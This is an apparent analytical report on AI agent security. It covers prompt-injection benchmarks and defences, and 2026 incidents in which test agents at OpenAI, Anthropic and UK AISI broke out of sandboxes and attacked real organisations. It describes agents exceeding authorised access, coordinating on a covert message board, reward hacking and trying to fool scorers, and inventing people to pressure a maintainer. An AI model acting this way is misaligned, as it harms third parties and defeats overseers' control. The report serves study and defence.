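| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Repetition alone cannot explain all of the increase. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

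1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For GPT-5.5, p is 0.0049, which gives 27% after 64 attempts. The true figure for repeating the same injections would be lower, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The measured rate was 65%, so the revisions must have helped. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 73%, more than the measured 31%, so the result doesn't show whether the revisions helped.

A real attacker can practise on a private copy of an agent before publishing a page, so 64 attempts is plausible. But each revision in this experiment targeted one known task, and a real attacker may not know what the user will ask or what else the agent will read. The original injections might be closer to what an agent usually encounters, and the revised ones to a determined attack on a particular product.

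In the last two columns, attacks that only change the answer succeeded more often against every agent than attacks that change files or send messages. Limiting an agent to read-only access prevents attacks that change files or send messages, but attacks that change the answer remain possible.

The success rate of attacks by people is lower when researchers count each attempt separately. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least some of the time, and an attacker who can make enough attempts needs only one to succeed.

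The type of agent also matters. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Newer models do better in their developers' tests. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% under the same conditions. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues did not run their revised attacks on Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so their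 table does not show how well either would resist an attacker with 64 attempts.

### Coding agents

A model that resists attacks on web pages may not resist them elsewhere. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) made 140 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks, using handwritten templates based on published techniques, and none worked. On a coding benchmark, up to 100% of handwritten attacks hidden in "skills" (files that explain to an agent how to do a kind of task) succeeded against the same models. These attacks may be so effective because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill. That might also explain why the restricted coding test of Opus 4.6 had such a different result.

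*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line, where hostile text can be in source files, settings, file names or program output. The study paired 40 tasks with 56 attacks, leaving out incompatible pairs, and ran 26,220 trials without defences on 19 models. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language model that judged the records, and 15.4% according to fixed checks for evidence such as a changed password file.

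Most of the 19 models were small or well behind the best of late 2026, so the average is a poor estimate for current products. The results still show that ability alone does not protect an agent. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked trials but also obeyed the attacker in 26.3%, often because it treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the job. A user who checked only the finished work might not have noticed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut many of its trials short. The rate of explicit refusals was 1% or less for every model.

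The software around a model also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, where only 102 (22%) succeeded. Some of that drop may be chance, because attacks that worked once would not all work again in the original program either.

### What defences cost in useful work

An agent that does nothing is immune to prompt injection, so a measure of security needs a measure of usefulness beside it. A common benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. According to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), researchers using it measure how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacks succeed. That paper also combines the last two:

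risk = attack success rate / share of tasks completed under attack

Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks. The starting rate was high because they chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Warning | The agent's instructions tell it to ignore orders in outside text | 14.3% |
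| Labels | Markers show where each piece of outside text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | A program rewords outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard | A separate classifier screens the text | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | A separate classifier screens the text | 43.8% |

The effect on task completion depended on the model. The warning reduced completion by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but raised it by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, presumably because those agents did less work on the attacker's instructions. Labels reduced completion by 18.3 points for Gemma and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. Paraphrasing made two of the five models slightly easier to attack.

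These attacks were fixed in advance, so the figures do not show how well a warning would work against an attacker who rewrites the text to overcome it. Anthropic has tested its safeguards for browser agents against an attacker that adapts over 100 attempts per environment, and reports that they reduced the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. For Opus 4.6 controlling a computer, VentureBeat reports a proportionally much smaller reduction, from 78.6% to 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

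Operators can also have a detector block suspicious pages before an agent reads them, but then the agent can't read harmless pages that the detector flags by mistake. Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 9,175 pairs of pages that were identical except for an injection in one of them. The share of attacks missed in the table is calculated from their accuracy and false-alarm rates. The last column assumes that an agent reads 20 harmless pages and that the errors are independent.

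| Detector, reading a page's HTML code | Attacks missed | Harmless pages flagged | Chance of losing at least one of 20 harmless pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4.0% | 56% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% | 24% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained to detect attacks in web pages, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models they tested. It had an advantage in the test because it was trained on other pages from the same collection. Its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it read a simplified text version of each page. The harmless pages were copies of pages on which attacks had appeared, so false alarm rates may differ on ordinary websites.

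Recognising an injection does not ensure that a model will ignore it. In about 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when Chen and colleagues asked it separately. Sonnet 5 both followed the injection and flagged the page on 19.7% of pages. That is higher than the 2.1% success rate in the earlier table, which counted only attacks that achieved their full goal. Here, a language model judged whether the agent had followed the injection at all. The low success rates of unrevised attacks may therefore leave out many cases in which a model partly obeyed.

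### CaMeL, a defence that does not rely on detection

Some defences limit what injected text can do even if the model believes it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a colleague's email address in some meeting notes and send that colleague a report. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

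1. One model reads only the researcher's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address, send the report to it.
2. A separate piece of software runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading outside text, a second model does it. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the expected form, in this case an email address.
4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it.
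5. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against fixed rules. If the rules do not allow the report to go to an address taken from the notes, it stops or asks the researcher.

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. It might still make the second model return the wrong address, so the final check is necessary. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

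The loss of capability would probably be greater for open-ended work on the web. An agent researching an unfamiliar protein often has to read one page before it knows what to search for next, so a program written in advance cannot contain every step. A request such as "do what this email asks" is harder still, because the user wants the agent to take instructions from outside text. CaMeL also does not check whether a page is true, so a false measurement in the right format can end up in the agent's report even if the attacker never controls the agent's actions.

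### How long the effects last

Data poisoning changes a model's weights, so its effects remain in every copy and every conversation until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Starting a new session does not remove a backdoor, though an operator who knows the trigger can avoid it. A prompt injection affects only the agents that read it, and normally ends when the task is over and the context is cleared. Its consequences can last longer if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

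An injection also lasts longer if an agent stores it in a note or a shared cache that other agents read. Deleting the original page then does not end the attack, because the operator also has to find the stored copies.

The two kinds of attack call for different precautions. Disconnecting an agent from the web stops it from reading new pages but leaves any backdoor in place. Carefully filtered training data reduces the risk of a backdoor, but a model trained on it may still follow instructions in a hostile page. The same page can do both kinds of harm, first as an injection when an agent reads it and later as training data if a developer's crawler collects it.

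## Incidents in training and testing at AI developers, 2026

Data poisoning and prompt injection both need an attacker, but in 2026 agents also broke into other organisations' systems, or tried to, while working on tasks their own developers or testers had set. The agents were looking for files, answers or information about how their work would be scored, and they went beyond their limits to get them.

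The known cases come from training runs and cybersecurity tests. To compare them, it helps to distinguish the access the operator intended, the access the agents actually had, and the access their tasks required.

### Two blocked tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI runs training and test tasks in sandboxes. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company meant some tasks to run offline and gave others limited browsing through a centrally controlled web cache. Agents got software from a package mirror, which had its own internet connection for fetching packages. Many sandboxes shared one set of credentials for the mirror.

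On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet to complete that referred to several files on Google Drive. The sandbox had no internet access, so the agent could not open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to finish. The mirror was one of the few things it could reach, and the agent tried to make it fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the mirror.

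On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file and left a note on the mirror: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A day later, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file. This experiment did have web access through the cache, and the agent searched for the file by name, digital fingerprint and sequence. When that failed, it guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and looked there using a stranger's access token that was already exposed online.

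The spreadsheet task lacked a connection. The protein task had web access but was missing a file. Web access did not supply that file, and it gave the agent more places to look, including one it had no permission to enter. OpenAI could have avoided both problems without live access by putting the files in the sandbox beforehand or dropping the tasks.

Other agents soon found the notes and added their own, until the mirror served as a message board. The shared credentials let them write to the mirror without breaking in. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the mirror, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security alarm in July did not know about the board or grasp the significance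 of the agents' messages.

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April, before either of the blocked tasks. The missing protein file explains why an agent later asked others for help, but not why agents had already begun to experiment with the mirror.

### How training can reward going out of bounds

The May tasks were part of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scored well. An impossible task distorts this process. Let q be the chance that an agent scores well while staying within its limits, and r the chance that it scores well by going around them. Other things being equal, training favours going around the limits when

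r > q

A model cannot succeed at an impossible task by proper means, so even a rare success by improper means trains it to use them, with no proper successes to counteract the effect. If the grader gives credit for reporting that a task is broken, the model can earn reward properly. OpenAI is now expanding its use of such graders.

OpenAI found examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend, in its training records. One agent had to publish a post on a local imitation of a social media site and give it a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a positive reward.

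OpenAI's staff also reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion. They found that as training went on, agents more often probed systems outside their tasks and more often shared data with one another, even where OpenAI had given them no tool for sharing it. This fits the argument, but a trend within one run could have other causes, such as a change in the mix of tasks. Training the same model with and without the impossible tasks would be a better test.

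### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In June and July, OpenAI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to have software packages from the mirror, but no internet access or contact with one another. For these tests, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, to measure the models' full abilities.

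On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the mirror. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the mirror unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and removed the shared credentials from new sandboxes. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet through the mirror again and set up a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

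OpenAI notes that the agents that devised the new board ran on an internal research model that it had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. The model might therefore have learned in training to look for such a route, and rebuilding the mirror would not have changed that. The agents could also have found the route independently.

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,200 agents that used the main board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents used flaws in the company's software and credentials they had found online to run commands on 41 of its production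 servers and download four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later.

The Decoder describes the goal as stealing test solutions, but according to METR, the agents could already produce the flags by then. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's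 version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag, and the intrusion could not have improved its score.

METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

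Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server". A few refused to take part, but 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

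### The part played by impossible tasks

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700.

METR explains the connection in four steps:

1. An agent with an impossible task searches widely for some other way to pass.
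2. Because the tasks concern existing software, the agent often thinks of downloading another version or looking for published instructions, which leads it to the package mirror.
3. On the mirror, it finds the other agents' messages.
4. Tens of thousands of agents started at the same time, some with budgets for several days of work, so those that met on the board could carry out large joint projects.

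The 93% figure is strong evidence that task difficulty mattered, but weaker evidence that impossibility itself was a factor. An agent that cannot solve its task works longer, which gives it more time to find the board. OpenAI also gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to take part. A very hard but solvable task might have had much the same effect.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks were impossible. METR cites an ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 of 898 tasks, well above the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate holds for OpenAI's version of the test, models must have reached some of the earlier correct answers by an unintended route.

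METR can confirm much of what happened in July but little about how it began. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The blocked tasks in May and the effects of training were out of scope, so the only evidence on them comes from OpenAI. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long records. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading.

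### Anthropic: models that believed they were offline

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes agents that attacked real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the machines online. As designed, the exercises needed only their own simulated network, so cutting the connection would not have reduced the agents' capability.

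Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
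| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded at first that the internet was a replica, then stopped once it recognised that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth when Anthropic published its assessment |

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the 141,006 runs it reviewed did not include some transcripts from machines that were also online. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others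 of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring about large, visible attacks, but it depended on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models, and the first search had shown that relevant records can easily be left out.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The models had false information about their surroundings and treated real systems as part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable. In September it wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now also blames biased reasoning (the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

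The new explanation rests partly on resampling, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did next. When the evidence made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The false prompt alone therefore does not explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

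Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In this case, clearly stating which systems were in scope might have prevented much of the harm, even with the internet connection open.

In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known, stopped on its own. Resampling weakened that evidence too, because the model continued its attack in most of the repeated attempts. It may have stopped the first time by chance.

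### The UK AI Security Institute: access given on purpose

At UK AISI, the sandbox worked as its operators intended. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. The institute had allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also contrasts the institute's deliberate use of internet access with its own cases, in which access resulted from a misconfiguration.

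In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

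Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained line of activity. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

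Downloading tools requires far less access than these agents had. A package mirror or an allowlist could have supplied many of the tools, and blocking uploads would have stopped the agent from proposing code or creating accounts in the ordinary way. These restrictions would have reduced realism, since a human attacker would not face them. The institute wrote that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

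Impossible tasks contributed here too, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that every solution lay outside the permitted scope. In other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes another factor from the institute's technical report: nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

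Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 ("An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing"), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September ("Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI").

### Faulty sandboxes, misaligned models or badly set tasks

| Case | Access intended | Access the agents had | What the task needed |
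|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spreadsheet, 8 May | Packages only | Packages, and a mirror that agents could write to | Files on Google Drive |
| OpenAI, protein file, 12–13 May | Packages, and the web through a controlled cache | The same, with a mirror that agents could write to | A file that the agents could not find |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July | Packages only, with agents kept apart | The internet and a shared message board, both through the mirror | Nothing online, but some tasks probably had no proper solution |
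| Anthropic, four incidents | None outside the exercise | The open internet | Only the exercise's own machines |
| UK AISI, July | The open internet | The open internet | Tools to download, and realistic conditions for an attacker |

Faulty containment is the simplest explanation for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. At OpenAI, separate mirrors that could not pass on arbitrary requests would have closed both the main route to the internet and the message board. But faulty containment cannot explain the institute's case, where no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. It also explains only how agents could reach other people's systems, not why they chose to attack them.

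The case for misalignment is strongest where agents knew they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, and Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company. Differences between models under the same conditions also suggest that the models themselves are a cause. In Anthropic's simulated replication of a capture-the-flag incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates may not carry over to real systems.

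Instructions can also change how the same model behaves. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. This makes it less likely that the models have a fixed intention to break out, but it also means that an agent may respect a limit mainly because its instructions state it, which is a weak safeguard in situations the instructions do not cover.

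The third explanation is that the models were not given what they needed to complete their tasks. This fits the two May tasks best, and it partly fits the incidents at Anthropic. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company, and the internal research model searched the internet after failing to reach its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it tried to give up and could not. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested on blocked web pages also broke access rules, even though they were not in a cybersecurity exercise that might have encouraged them to.

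However, a blocked task is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to break the rules. The institute's agents went out of bounds even in some runs where they could have solved the task properly, and most of the agents in OpenAI's July tests never joined the message board. Nobody has yet measured how much a blocked task affects rule-breaking. The best available test would give the same model matched tasks, one solvable within its limits and one not, and compare how often it broke the rules on each.

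The explanations are compatible because they concern different stages. A blocked task gives an agent a reason to look for another route, its training and instructions affect which routes it will try, and the sandbox determines which routes are available. If this is right, lowering the access level makes an agent safer only if the agent can still do the work, or can stop and report that it can't. Raising the access level does not always prevent blocked tasks. The agent looking for the protein file had web access, and when it failed, it used a stranger's token.

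### Missing safeguards, missing rates and self-reporting

In all the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI that involved cybersecurity tests, the models ran without some of the protections that customers get. Anthropic later found that the filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that Claude Code's check on risky actions would have blocked two of them. OpenAI reports that its review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both companies tested their own safeguards after the incidents, on attacks they already knew about. The results suggest that the same behaviour is less likely in products, but do not show how much less. The cybersecurity tests also told the models to carry out attacks, which few users ask for.

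The incidents cannot be converted to a common rate, because UK AISI counted runs and actions, Anthropic counted runs and incidents, and METR counted agents that used one message board. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched in July, so the 1,200 on the board could be 6% of them if it launched 20,000 or 1.5% if it launched 80,000. Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because agents on the board drew one another into the attack. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts are not a suitable denominator either, because in most of them Claude probably had neither an internet connection nor a reason to attack anything.

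Most of the evidence comes from organisations describing their own mistakes. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* (2026) quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Developers can gain from making their models sound powerful, and from blaming a broken test or an unreleased prototype. OpenAI stresses that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved.

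Evidence of the attacks also comes from outside the AI developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and GitHub confirmed that UK AISI's agents had broken its terms of service. The explanations for the attacks are harder to check. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR writes that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its wording. METR stands by its conclusions and states that the redactions removed nothing important to them, except where the report says otherwise. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the dates of Anthropic's incidents, and access to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

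The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. A developer that has not searched its records could therefore have had similar, unreported incidents without knowing it.

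## Access rules in deployed products and in laboratories

The access rules that developers set for their own products and tests are indirect evidence of how they judge the trade-off. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents both block network access by default, but users can turn it on. UK AISI gave agents open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests until the incidents of July 2026. All three organisations have since tightened their laboratory rules, and each stopped some work to do so.

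### Codex: open for setup, closed for the agent

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work in the company's cloud instead of on the user's machine. OpenAI handles the network for such a task in this order:

1. The user chooses an internet setting for the environment in which the task will run. The default is off.
2. A setup script runs with full internet access, typically to install the libraries that the code needs.
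3. The script ends and the agent takes over, without internet access unless the user has turned it on.
4. If the user has turned it on, the agent can reach either every site or only those on an allowlist, and the user can also limit the types of request.
5. The user reviews the agent's output and the log of its work, as OpenAI recommends.

The order matters because an agent decides what to do next partly from what it reads, so malicious instructions on a web page can redirect it. They cannot redirect a setup script, which follows fixed commands. The script can still download a malicious package, which may run its own code while the network is open, so the order protects mainly against prompt injection.

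For the protein analysis, the script could install the library that reads structure files and download this week's entries from the Protein Data Bank. The agent would then have nearly current data without live access. This arrangement fails if the agent discovers partway through the analysis that it needs a paper the script didn't download.

OpenAI cites four risks as reasons for the default: prompt injection, the theft of code or secrets, malware or vulnerable code entering the project, and the use of material with licence restrictions. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub. The description contains a hidden instruction to run a command that sends the latest commit message (a programmer's note on a saved change) to an outside server. That server is not on OpenAI's preset list of common development sites, and the command uses POST, so either of the optional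 limits would stop it. An attacker who knew the list could try to send the data to a permitted site instead.

OpenAI warns that finding the right domains for an allowlist may take trial and error. A user who doesn't want to do this can allow every domain with one setting, so the default is a poor indicator of how much access agents have in practice.

### Permission prompts and isolation in Anthropic's products

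In its basic form, Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, where a mistake can damage more than a temporary copy. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and concluded that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each.

The approval rate alone does not prove this, because most of the requests may have been harmless, and careful users would have approved those too. A better test would be to slip in some harmful requests and count how many users approve them.

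Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the project's folder and blocks network access by default. The agent seldom has to ask permission within those limits, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. If users had been refusing 7 of every 100 prompts, and the sandbox removed only prompts they would have approved, they would now refuse 7 of the remaining 16 and might well read them more carefully. That is the best case, though, and the 84% measures the drop in interruptions, not how many accidents or attacks the sandbox prevented.

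Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. To supervise an agent this way, they have to notice when it goes wrong, which becomes harder as its commands grow more complicated or several agents run at once. Anthropic's "auto mode" takes over some of the approvals and catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. If an agent attempted five such actions and each had an independent chance of being caught, at least one would get through about 61% of the time.

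Anthropic did not want Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, to rely on approval prompts, because few of its users could judge a shell command. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access the folder the user selects and almost nothing else on the computer. Users can make a folder read-only, allow writing, or allow writing but not deleting. In the chat product claude.ai, code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A mistake there can do little damage, but the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the files on the user's computer.

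Tighter isolation caused practical problems. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and left only code execution inside. Companies using Cowork also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

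### Laboratory rules after the July incidents

Flaws in a single service at OpenAI, the package mirror, were enough to give agents internet access. The company now aims to build its networks so that one compromised program or service does not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal systems. It also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above during training and tests that involve tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

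Anthropic's changes of 31 August concern its own tests and those that outside organisations run on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, a cybersecurity test now has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model itself. Anthropic also asks testers to do the following:

- check the network configuration before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape from the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision;
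- confirm that every task has a solution;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

Testers also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can be false, as it was in the July incidents, and a model that notices may then doubt whether other things are real.

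Anthropic wants tasks to be solvable because an agent that cannot complete a task often looks for another way, which makes it more likely to leave the permitted scope. The company also suspects that flawed training tasks, including ones that allow cheating, contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several public Claude models. This comparison is stronger evidence than the trends in OpenAI's training records, but it concerns tasks that reward cheating, and such tasks are not always impossible.

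In October Anthropic went further and cut internet access for all its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around its page-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

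The August default covered only cybersecurity tests and allowed exceptions. The October decision covers every evaluation, so it must also affect tests of ordinary browsing. A snapshot can replace the live web in some of those tests, but not in a test of how an agent fills in forms on real sites or handles pages that change.

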